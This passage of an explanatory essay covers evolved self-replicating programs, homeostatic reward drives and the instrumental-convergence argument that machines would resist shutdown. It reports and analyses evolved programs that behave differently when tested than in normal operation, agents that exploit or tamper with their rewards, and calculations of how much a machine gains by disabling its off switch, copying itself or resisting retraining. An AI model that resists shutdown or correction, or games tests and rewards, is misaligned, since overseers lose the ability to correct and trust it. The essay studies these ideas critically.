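Ray and Ofria both began with a program written to copy itself. Whether copying can begin without such a program is a harder question. Cotler and colleagues note that the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in the programming language Lisp.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tried a "primordial soup" of 131,072 programs. Each consisted of 64 random bytes in a very simple language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions. Every round went as follows:

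1. The computer paired the programs at random.
2. It joined each pair end to end, making one program of 128 bytes.
3. It ran the joined program, which could overwrite any part of itself.
4. It cut the result in half and returned both halves to the soup.

The experiment did not reward programs for copying or for anything else. Even so, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. One of these programs was a palindrome. It copied itself into its neighbour one byte at a time in reverse order, and the copy still matched the original because a palindrome reads the same in both directions.

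Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that the replicators arose mainly from the interaction between programs. Replicators present by luck from the start should have taken over early, but only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% when the researchers put one hand-written replicator into each starting soup. Random mutation didn't seem to be the explanation either, since takeovers were about as frequent without it.

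But all these experiments detected replicators only after they had taken over. The researchers had no reliable way to find a single replicator, which might appear and be overwritten before it spread. By 2026 they had a detector that places a program next to random bytes, runs it, and repeats this with the resulting copy over several generations. A program passes if enough of its bytes reliably reappear in the right positions.

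In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used the detector to re-examine the argument by counting how many programs they had to test, on average, before the first replicator appeared. Two of them, Luca Versari and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had also worked on *Computational Life*, whose family of simple languages is called BFF.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
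|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, with an even chance that each is an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the byte 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup was about six times as efficient as uniform random sampling. But random sampling did better than the soup when instructions were made more common, and better still when the byte 64 was too. Each program is 64 bytes long, so a program that starts reading and writing 64 places apart copies itself exactly over its neighbour. With both changes, random sampling needed about one fiftieth as many programs as the soup.

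So replicators can appear without interaction. But the comparison is less one-sided than the bottom row suggests, because people chose that distribution with some knowledge of the language. The method also replaces every byte each time, whereas an interaction in the soup changes only about 1% or 2% of them. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tested programs that mutated separately at similar rates. With all bytes equally likely, finding a replicator took 200 million programs at a 2% mutation rate and 950 million at 0.5%, far more than in the soup. With the best distribution it took between 520,000 and 1.9 million, fewer than in the soup, so the choice of bytes mattered more than whether the programs interacted.

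Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a program that runs alone has nothing to copy itself onto. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far the soup could build new strings from previously copied ones. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over. In the 2024 experiments, this would have looked as if no replicator had arisen.

Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and saw no replicators even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. In a variant of the language they wrote one of 25 bytes, but still none arose on their own. Hand-written replicators placed in either soup often took over quickly. The soups could therefore support replicators but were very unlikely to produce them, probably because they had to be so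 long.

### Evolution in the code of a real processor

Ray thought that real machine code might be too brittle to evolve. A later experiment by some of the same Google researchers suggests that whether it is depends on the processor and the surroundings (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*). They began with 524,288 random programs for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor, simulated in software. Each program was 32 bytes long and could access only its own bytes and its neighbour's, so a stray instruction couldn't crash anything else.

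The researchers divided the population into 32 groups and gave each group a mathematical formula to calculate. Before a program could meet a partner, it took a test on three inputs. Passing raised its chance of a meeting from 30% to as much as 100%, but the program still had to copy itself during the meeting.

Replicators arose consistently. The earliest used all 32 bytes for copying, with a long chain of instructions that moved two bytes at a time. Later replicators replaced them by using an instruction that copies a whole block, which left most of the program free for calculation. These compact replicators also withstood mutations better, and they took over even without the test, although more slowly.

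Cicala and colleagues then penalised long calculations. With their usual penalty, a program that passed the test but used all 512 permitted steps had a 70% chance of a meeting, while one that finished in 64 steps had about a 96% chance. Most populations then evolved programs that halted as soon as they had the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently in the test and in meetings. Register D, a small storage slot in the processor, held the input (a number from 0 to 15) during the test and 0 during every meeting. Some programs halted if the register held anything other than 0, so they stopped early in most tests but continued in meetings and copied themselves. This behaviour became more common as the penalty increased.

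Unlike Ofria's programs, these had no fast copying to hide, because the test rewarded correct and quick answers. But they too had come to use a difference between the test and normal operation as a cue, which the researchers had never intended. They responded to whether one number was zero, so the cue is easy to see in this case.

### Who does the evolving in malware?

Outside the laboratory, people have supplied most of the variation among self-replicating programs. Dibbell's Wired article follows a young virus writer from New York who called himself Hellraiser. In 1990 he found a virus called Jerusalem on his computer, studied it for weeks and released his own version. It was essentially the same program, except that he had replaced a few characters with the tag "SKISM-1" as a signature.

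Hellraiser had been a graffiti writer and liked the idea that a virus could carry his name around the world, so the drive to spread in this case was his rather than the virus's.

Antivirus programs added a strong form of selection. Dibbell describes how scanners searched for characteristic fragments of known viruses, and virus writers responded by encrypting their programs. An encrypted virus needs an unencrypted routine to unlock it, so scanners began looking for that routine. A Bulgarian programmer known as Dark Avenger then wrote a "polymorphic" virus, which randomly rearranged its unlocking routine every time it copied itself. In response, antivirus companies developed scanners that could recognise most of the rearrangements by their general pattern.

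This resembles the contest between hosts and parasites in Tierra, but people made each move. A polymorphic virus generates variation by itself, but its offspring don't inherit the useful variations. If one copy happens to have an arrangement that scanners miss, its offspring will rearrange the routine again and are no more likely to escape than any other copy, so the population doesn't improve.

In 1993 Mark Ludwig, a physicist who had left academic research, published a program meant to supply the missing inheritance by letting polymorphic viruses pass successful disguises on to their offspring. According to Dibbell, these viruses easily evaded the scanners of the time in Ludwig's experiments. They would meet all three conditions for selection, but only in their disguises, since the rest of each virus would stay as its author wrote it.

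Dibbell wrote in 1995 that viruses in the wild had never been known to evolve by themselves, and Spafford had reached the same view a year earlier. Neither account can rule out later cases, but both show that a growing variety of viruses is poor evidence of independent evolution. The virus population changed by selection, since scanners and operating systems eliminated some variants and not others, but it depended on programmers for new variants, much as Butler's machines depended on people to improve them.

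### Survival behaviour without foresight

When an experimenter sets the rules, selection can even favour self-destruction. Lehman and colleagues describe a team at the University of Freiburg that evolved players for the video game Q\*bert and selected them by score. One player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, and collected the points for killing the enemy. Because of a bug, the game didn't count this as the loss of a life, so the player kept doing it.

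Selection also often preserves a program's design rather than the individual program, and protecting a design may require no behaviour. When researchers breed programs to solve problems, the programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing. Lehman and colleagues explain that this extra code is an advantage because a random change is more likely to hit it and leave the working code intact. The extra code helps a design survive into the next generation, but it does not keep any particular program running.

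The programs in Tierra and Avida acquired real defences, some of which would look clever if a person had devised them. Ofria's case comes closest to suggesting a goal, because the population evolved a new trick after an earlier one was blocked. A program that halted on a fixed set of numbers had no alternative when the numbers changed, but other programs, with different mutations, passed the new test and left more descendants. Nothing in Ofria's account suggests that a single program tried one method and then another, as an animal can when it wants to get past a fence and tries the gate before looking for a gap.

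Selection might still produce more than reflexes. Most of the programs in these experiments had fewer than a hundred instructions, which leaves little room to model the future or search through possible plans. Evolution produced animals that can do both, and it might produce software that can too, if the programs were larger and planning helped them survive or reproduce. To test whether an evolved program could plan, researchers would have to block its usual defence and see whether that same program, without further mutation, found another.

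## Can a survival drive be built in, by rule or by reward?

Tierra's programs acquired their defences through a long series of random errors, but an engineer can build a drive directly. Two researchers in England did so in the late 1940s with war-surplus parts, and one of their machines could change its own wiring.

### Tortoises and the homeostat

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots in 1948 and 1949. He named them Elmer and Elsie, but they became known as tortoises for their shells and the way they moved. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and two motors. A tortoise headed for moderate light and turned away from very bright light. Its charger stood in a hutch with a bright lamp, which repelled the tortoise while its battery was full. As the battery ran down, the circuit that amplified the sensor's signal weakened, so the tortoise responded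 to the lamp as if it were dimmer. It then drove into the hutch and recharged.

A tortoise could reach the hutch from different parts of the room and turn aside when it bumped into something. But it couldn't learn, and its rule connected a low battery with light rather than electricity, so if someone had put a similar lamp in another corner, it might have driven there and run flat. The Johns Hopkins Beast, an American robot of the 1960s, had a similar limitation. It wandered the white halls of a laboratory looking for black wall outlets to plug itself into, and would probably have done badly in a building with white outlets.

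W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, completed his homeostat in March 1948. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. When one magnet moved away from the centre, it changed the currents that pushed the others. Some settings of the connections brought all four magnets back to the centre after a disturbance, while others drove them further away. If a magnet went outside its limits, a switch in that unit moved to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had picked at random. The switching continued until a combination of settings kept every magnet within its limits.

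When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two magnets together, the homeostat could usually find settings that worked again, whereas a tortoise could not revise its response to light. But the homeostat could not change which quantity it kept steady or the limits it kept it within. Its drive to keep the magnets centred also did nothing to maintain its power supply, so it had no drive to stay switched on.

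### Drive as a distance

With reinforcement learning, a designer can specify the condition to maintain and let the machine discover how. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the mathematics for animals. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps body temperature, blood sugar and similar quantities within a narrow range. Each quantity has a set point, its ideal value. In the simplest version, with one quantity, the drive is the distance from the set point, and the reward is the reduction in that distance:

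drive = |set point − current level|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose that a robot's battery works best at a level of 100 and that overcharging damages it.

| Change in level | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| 100 to 120 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 80 to 60 | 20 | 40 | −20 |

The same 20 units of charge can therefore be a reward or a punishment. The full formula combines several needs and can make large deviations count for more. For example, if the drive is the square of the distance, going from 60 to 80 gives a reward of 1,200, while going from 80 to 100 gives only 400. This matches the finding that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier.

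The theory also needs discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Without it, a robot that charges straight from 60 to 100 earns 40, and so does one that first lets its battery fall to 10, because it loses 50 and then gains 90. If each step of delay cuts a reward by a tenth, letting the battery fall first earns only −50 + 81, or 31. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps deviations from the set point smallest over time.

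An animal can't learn to avoid death by experiencing it, but Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to stay away from extreme states they had never visited. One agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time, at first in random directions. Over a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. A random walk usually turns back before going far, and by the time the agent returned to the same place, it had learned that stepping outwards was penalised.

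The agent stayed out of danger without any notion of death. But this kind of learning requires danger to build gradually, as when a battery runs down. An operator can switch off a fully charged robot in an instant, with no earlier change in battery level, so the robot would not learn to avoid the switch from a drive to stay charged alone.

### Drives that can be satisfied

Now suppose that the robot receives a reward of 1 for every unit of charge it takes in, with no set point and no penalty for losing charge. It can collect unlimited reward by repeatedly draining and refilling its battery. Under the homeostatic reward, draining 20 units and restoring them gives a net reward of zero. Some researchers have therefore proposed bounded rewards of this kind as a safer choice, since an agent has less to gain from extreme behaviour.

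*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that planning methods can find the best behaviour for such a drive in tasks of a fixed length. An agent that learns by trial and error may not find it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in two small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earned more for getting there sooner. It also had three needs that could build up over time, which it relieved by seeing new views, picking up objects, and opening or closing doors. The drive started at 0.75, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 from relief per attempt.

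Metoyer then gave some agents a button that set all three needs to zero. The best strategy, pressing it once or twice and still going to the goal, earned at least 1.46 in every layout checked. An agent that gave up on the goal could earn at most 0.75. The table shows how many of 20 agents learned the task under each arrangement, with slowly growing needs and the usual training settings.

| Rewards and actions available | Agents that learned the task |
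|---|---|
| Reward for the goal only | 11 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, no button | 20 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, free button | 1 of 20 |
| Button that costs 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| Button that costs 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 |
| Button that costs 1 per press | 20 of 20 |

The needs stopped helping once the agents could relieve them without doing the task. Across all the settings Metoyer tried in this world, 2 of 80 agents succeeded when they had a button that relieved their needs directly, compared with 71 of 80 without the button. In the second world, 0 of 20 succeeded with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

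The agents in the table's third row pressed the button on only about 6% of their steps, less often than the 14% expected from random choices. Their behaviour otherwise stayed close to random, and Metoyer says it is safer to conclude that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper. One plausible reason is that picking up the key and opening the door brought little reward once the button had relieved their needs.

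Metoyer also tried an unbounded bonus, which gave an agent a fixed reward every time it picked something up or changed a door. All 20 agents exploited it, averaging about 297 pick-ups per attempt and collecting a bonus of 77, roughly a hundred times the most that the bounded needs could give.

But the bound didn't always prevent pointless repetition. When needs grew quickly in the first world, 18 of 20 agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, although this earned them less than reaching the goal. The habit disappeared when Metoyer turned off a routine rescaling step in the training, and it did not last in the second world. All the agents used one learning algorithm in very simple surroundings, so the results may not carry over to other systems. But they show that limiting what an agent can gain from a drive does not guarantee that it will learn the behaviour the drive was meant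 to encourage.

### Drives that nobody wrote

Metoyer chose the needs and decided what relieved them. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), David Ackley and Michael Littman left those choices to evolution. They simulated agents that lived among food, predators and hiding places. An agent died if it ran out of energy or a predator caught it, and it could reproduce once it had stored enough energy.

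Each agent had two neural networks, which are programs that turn input numbers into output numbers through many adjustable connections. The evaluation network scored the agent's current situation, and the action network chose where to move. At every step, learning worked as follows:

1. The evaluation network scored the new situation.
2. The agent compared this score with the previous one.
3. If the score had risen, the action network became more likely to repeat the last move in similar situations. If it had fallen, that move became less likely.

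An agent inherited both networks, with occasional mutations. Its evaluation network then stayed the same for life, while its action network changed as it learned. The simulation had no separate measure of success, so an evaluation network spread only if agents that had it left more offspring. Nobody programmed the agents to value food. If an agent inherited an evaluation network that gave high scores to places near food, it learned to approach food and was more likely to live long enough to pass the network on.

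Ackley and Littman compared populations by how long they lasted before dying out. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) reports that populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest. Populations that could only learn lasted almost as long, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner. Survival times are therefore weak evidence that evolved evaluations made much difference.

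The genes provide better evidence. Mutations gradually make a gene vary across a population unless selection removes the variants. In early generations, the genes that made agents evaluate being near food as good stayed fairly constant, while the genes for initial behaviour varied. This suggests that agents needed the evaluation to learn to approach food. Later the pattern reversed. Agents inherited the habit of approaching food and no longer had to learn it, so the evaluation genes began to vary.

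Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Learning keeps a population alive long enough for evolution to make the learned behaviour innate. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, the drive could then decay while the behaviour continued. An agent born late in the run might have gone straight to food even if its evaluation network no longer favoured food. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

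This experiment is the clearest model of a drive that nobody programmed, but its designers did make the drive easier to evolve. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation network received the agent's "health" and "energy" as inputs, the two numbers that determined which agents died and which reproduced. They gave their own agents inputs that were harder to interpret, in abstract worlds with 16 states and four actions. In some of these worlds, the agents still evolved fairly accurate evaluations. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often led to better behaviour than accurate evaluations would have.

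Batali and Grundy also explain why a survival drive can't come from learning alone. Learning requires a standard for judging whether a change in behaviour was an improvement. If the system learned that standard too, it must have used another standard to do so, and the series has to end with one it didn't learn. Evolution supplied this unlearned standard in animals, and a programmer or evolution can supply it in a machine. A machine may well learn to protect itself, but only by using a standard it already had.

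The standard need not mention survival. Ackley and Littman's early agents valued being near food, which kept them alive because of how their world worked. Reproduction may need a standard of its own. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that used energy even when they did nothing and learned from a reward based on energy. The agents lost interest in mating, presumably because it brought them no energy. Their interest returned when the researchers added a separate reward for mating.

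### Man and Damasio's vulnerable machines

The simulated agents could lose only numbers in a computer's memory. Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, wanted machines with physical bodies that could be damaged. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal", as living things do.

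They saw feelings as signals that something needs repair. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they thought a machine that senses its own vulnerability should act to reduce threats to its existence. It would first have to monitor its internal state. They hoped that soft robotics, which uses flexible materials instead of rigid parts, would supply suitable bodies. For example, a soft skin full of sensors could register a cut, much as human skin does. They also expected deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to help.

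One objection is that a machine can monitor damage without trying to survive. A car warns its driver when the oil pressure is low, and the driver decides whether to stop. Such warnings provide much of the practical benefit that Man and Damasio wanted. They would presumably reply that a robot far from help has to decide for itself. That is a good reason to let the robot protect itself while it works, but not to make self-preservation the goal that governs all its other goals.

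Such a goal could also conflict with what people want from the machine. A fire brigade might buy a robot to enter buildings too dangerous for firefighters, but one that put its own survival first might not go in. Asimov's laws avoided this conflict by ranking self-protection last.

A vulnerable body also probably wouldn't settle whose goals a machine has, because engineers would still choose the set points and decide what counted as damage. But people don't choose their own hunger either, so a goal's outside origin doesn't prove that it isn't the agent's own. Whether such a body would give a machine real needs or feelings is a separate question.

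### When the sensor and the need come apart

A drive responds to a measurement, which can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate how much a food will reduce a need, because digestion takes too long. Saccharin tastes like a source of energy but provides none, and animals seek it anyway. Animals can also fail to seek something that would meet a need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reproduced in simulation, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths. They did not learn to peck one that sent the same amount directly to their stomachs, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well.

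A robot that earns rewards for a battery reading of 100 could also earn them by changing the reading. It might then sit idle with a perfect score until the battery went flat, so a drive meant to keep the robot running would have helped cause its failure. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed levers to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires. In Metoyer's experiment, a small penalty for each press solved the problem. But Metoyer knew exactly which action was tampering and could penalize it. The designer of a more capable system may not know every way it could change its own readings.

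A drive can also go wrong when its sensors work properly. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received a distinctive signal shortly before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days they learned to warm up when the signal came, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the injection, and the learned response pushed their temperature above normal. They adjusted over several more days without alcohol, which a tortoise heading for the wrong lamp could not have done.

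Some systems can revise their own rewards. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), simulated creatures updated their reward functions as they learned, without outside intervention. The population abandoned a behaviour that had earned rewards at first but proved harmful. Such updating might correct a badly chosen drive, but by Batali and Grundy's argument, it still depends on a standard the creatures did not learn.

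### Does a reward become a goal?

People can program a survival drive, if a rule or a reward counts as one. Grey Walter did it with a lamp and a fading battery, and Keramati and Gutkin's reward takes two lines of arithmetic. What a system learns from training on such a reward is much less certain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) disputes the common assumption that the system will go on to pursue whatever the reward measured, which it calls the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". It does so partly because training is never perfect and covers only some of the situations the system may later face.

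For example, a robot rewarded for staying charged might train in a building where every charger is blue. It could learn to keep its battery full by any available means, or just to approach blue objects when the battery is low. Both habits would earn the same reward in training. If the owner then painted the chargers red, a robot with the first habit would look for another source of power, while one with the second might stop beside a blue filing cabinet and run out of power.

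## Would a machine with some other goal come to protect itself?

The robots that learned to keep their batteries charged had a reward tied to their own condition, but the robot in Stuart Russell's best-known example is told only to fetch coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell argues that this robot would still have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, because it can't fetch the coffee if it stops working.

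Russell has put the same reasoning on a lecture slide, but it is incomplete. A coffee machine can't make coffee when unplugged either, yet it doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging it. The conclusion needs more premises about what the robot knows and how it chooses.

### The premises

The argument is older than the coffee robot. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a robot that plays chess, and Omohundro (2008) claimed that even this would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more generally. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some things are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence, and self-preservation comes first on his list. Spelled out, the case for self-preservation has five premises:

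1. The machine has a goal that depends on what happens later.
2. It will probably achieve more of that goal if it is still running later.
3. It can foresee that someone may switch it off, and it can do something about it.
4. It chooses actions by how much it expects them to advance the goal.
5. Preventing the shutdown costs less than the shutdown would, and nothing in the goal counts against preventing it.

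If all five hold, the machine will act to keep itself running, even if its designers did not give it survival as a final goal, a possibility Bostrom notes.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, challenged engineers' assurance that they can always unplug a robot. A chess robot can't win games while unplugged, so if it chooses actions by how many games it expects to win, it will try to stop engineers from unplugging it. If it expects an engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill that engineer, because nothing in its goal of winning at chess counts against murder.

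Omohundro argues in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a machine would come to choose its actions in this single-minded way because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro expects a machine that can improve its own design to remove such flaws until it consistently picks the action with the best expected result. Bostrom is more cautious because an agent that seldom meets anyone who could exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. A perfectly consistent machine might also care only about the next minute, in which case the first premise would rarely hold.

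Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", which Omohundro used for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so. Similarly, a machine might work out once that it should disable a switch. That would be a drive, meaning a standing disposition, only if the machine kept responding to threats this way.

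### What staying on is worth

Suppose that a machine earns 1 unit for every step it works. After each step there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off for good, and it values each later step at 0.95 of the one before. The second step is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average, the third is worth 0.855 × 0.855, and so on:

expected total = 1 + 0.855 + 0.855² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.855) ≈ 6.9

If the machine could rule out shutdown, only the discounting would remain:

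total = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

The machine therefore gains by preventing shutdown if doing so takes away less than about 13.1 units. Even if disabling the switch took the whole first step, so that the machine earned nothing in that step and still ran the usual risk at the end of it, its expected total would be 0.855 × 20, or 17.1 units.

The result depends heavily on how much the machine values the future:

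| Value of each step relative to the one before | Expected total with the 10% risk | Total with shutdown prevented | Most it is worth paying to prevent shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 | 90.8 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 | 13.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| The task lasts one step | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The machine must also know about the threat. If it doesn't know the switch exists, it expects 20 units whatever it does. If it knows about the switch but can't reach it or influence the people who can, it can do no better than keep working. The size of the threat matters too. With a factor of 0.95 and a 1% chance of shutdown after each step, preventing shutdown is worth only about 3.2 units.

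So far the shutdown has earned the machine nothing. Suppose the designers credit it with 20 units on the step after someone switches it off. It then loses nothing by the shutdown and has no reason to interfere. But the amount has to be exactly right, because with less than 20 units the machine still gains by resisting, and with more it gains by getting itself switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models the problem as a game between a human and a robot, mentions a similar limitation in earlier work, which could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

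Bostrom points out that giving a machine a goal with a natural end, as in the last row of the table, may not remove the problem. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then count them repeatedly to be more certain that it had succeeded. Each check would add less than the one before, but the machine would continue if no other action served its goal better. Still, this gives it only a weak reason to resist shutdown. If it is already 99.9% sure of success, further checking can add at most a thousandth of the goal's value, and fighting off an operator would probably not be worth so small a gain.

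### Copies as spares and as workers

A machine can also keep its work going by copying itself. According to Omohundro, copies protect against the loss of any one machine, and several together may achieve more than one. Using the same numbers, suppose that there are two copies, each with an independent 10% risk of stopping at each step, and that the second is only a spare. The work continues as long as either is running. The chance of that after *n* steps is 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.81ⁿ, which gives an expected total of about 9.5.

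| Arrangement | Expected total |
|---|---|
| One machine | 6.9 |
| Two copies, one as a spare, on a computer that an operator switches off as a whole | 6.9 |
| Two copies, one as a spare, on separate computers with separate risks | 9.5 |
| Two copies, each doing useful work of its own | 13.8 |

Omohundro expects such systems to spread their copies over different places, because a spare copy is useless if the same event stops both it and the original.

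Copying can weaken a machine's reason to protect itself. With a spare on a separate computer, preventing its own shutdown is worth 10.5 units to the original machine instead of 13.1. If the spare were certain to take over and do the job equally well, preventing shutdown would be worth nothing. Bostrom therefore thinks that, for software that can duplicate itself, surviving as a particular running program may matter little and keeping the same final goal may matter more. Such a machine might let an operator delete it if a copy remained, but resist retraining. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro also expects each copy to keep protecting itself to some extent, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of another's.

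A machine has reason to copy itself only to the extent that extra workers or spares would help it reach its goal. A robot fetching one cup of coffee gains little from a second robot and nothing from a thousandth.

### Counting goals

A calculation with one invented goal can't support a claim about nearly all goals. Such a claim requires specifying which goals are possible and how to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, did this for a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model lists the world's possible states, the actions available in each, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues varied the reward function while keeping the rest of the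 model fixed.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off permanently or go to either of two rooms, where it can stay indefinitely, and only its average reward over an unlimited future counts. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states: off, the first room and the second room. The best policy always ends in the state with a reward of 3. That state is "off" in two of the six cases, so staying on is best in the other four. With nine rooms, switching off would be best in only one case in ten.

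Turner and colleagues proved a general result about all the ways of rearranging which states get which rewards in any reward function. For any one state in which an agent could stay for ever, at least as many of these arrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether. In the game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost is stuck at "game over", while one who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of scoring Pac-Man would therefore favour staying alive, even those that look nothing like the real score.

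The proof covers only optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings, though they expect their main conclusions to apply there too. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future. If the agent looked only one step ahead, and each state's reward were drawn independently from the same distribution, the two directions in their main example would be equally likely to be best. Another of their theorems holds however much the agent discounts future reward, but it requires one choice to offer a copy of everything the other offers, and they admit that few environments are so symmetrical.

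In the theorem, "most" also means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one without a harmful incentive. The theorem shows that avoiding shutdown can follow from the structure of a world, even if the machine has no human-like instinct. It doesn't show how likely a particular robot is to resist.

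### Can designers attach conditions to the goal?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the instrumental argument reads human motives into machines. His essay for Human Progress begins with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which learns of the crew's plan to disconnect it and starts killing them. Boudry says we find HAL believable because, until recently, all the agents with goals that we knew of had evolved. A chess program plays to win, but its goal covers only one game, or even one move, and it doesn't resist someone who switches it off one move before checkmate. He says today's language models are just as indifferent to being switched off, although shutdown experiments have cast doubt on that.

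The chess program is a poor counterexample to Omohundro's argument because it fails the third premise. It calculates only with pieces and squares, so it doesn't consider the possibility that someone will unplug it. Omohundro's robot can predict events away from the board. The chess program does show that a system can be very good at a task without protecting itself, which some popular versions of the argument overlook.

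Boudry's more important proposal is to have a future machine pursue its goal "only while you are running and subject at all times to further instructions". The first condition could mean that the machine earns units only while it is running. That was already true of the machine in the calculation above, and preventing a shutdown was still worth 13.1 units to it because it counted the steps it would lose. The condition could also mean that the machine's score is its average per step worked. It would then score 1 with or without a shutdown and have nothing to gain by resisting. The everyday wording fits both versions, so an engineer would have to write the second one explicitly.

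The second condition would require the machine to obey an order to shut down. This contradicts the fifth premise, because resisting would now work against the machine's goal. But a machine that must obey every order it receives might still achieve its goal better if the order never arrived, so the condition must forbid blocking the order as well as disobeying it.

Boudry also suggests a rule that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists at all. In the calculation, a machine that resisted would get nothing if the rule took effect and 20 units if it didn't, compared with 6.9 for leaving the switch alone. It would gain by resisting only if it expected to escape the rule more than about 34% of the time. The rule therefore works if whoever enforces it can detect most resistance, including forms the designers didn't think of.

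In the discussion of the essay at Human Progress, one reader objected that Boudry treats the goal designers specify as the goal a system learns. The robot that learned to approach blue objects instead of chargers shows how these can differ. Boudry replied to another reader that engineered systems have goals subordinate to outside control. Designers should aim for that, but his reply doesn't address the concern that training may fail to achieve it.

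Boudry offered a better counterexample in the same discussion: an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up, which plainly has no final goal of surviving. The reader answered that the drone must still keep itself intact until it arrives, because it can't attack if it crashes on the way. Boudry said that the drone merely follows a strategy and would not care if someone overruled the order and switched it off. Whether that is true depends on how its makers wrote the goal. If all that counts is destroying the target, switching the drone off in mid-flight defeats the goal as a crash would. If cancelling the order leaves the drone with nothing to achieve, it has no reason to resist.

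Boudry concludes that a robust drive for self-preservation arises only under specific conditions, not automatically once a machine is intelligent enough. The five premises are such conditions, so the disagreement is over how often future machines will meet them. A company that wants a machine to run a project for months has to give it a long horizon, knowledge of its surroundings and some means of acting on them. Whether the machine comes to protect itself then depends largely on whether its goal allows for shutdown, and Boudry is more confident than Omohundro that designers will get this right.

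### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes Bostrom's inference that if something would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent is likely to pursue it. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him pursue his own ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what the agent is likely to pursue.

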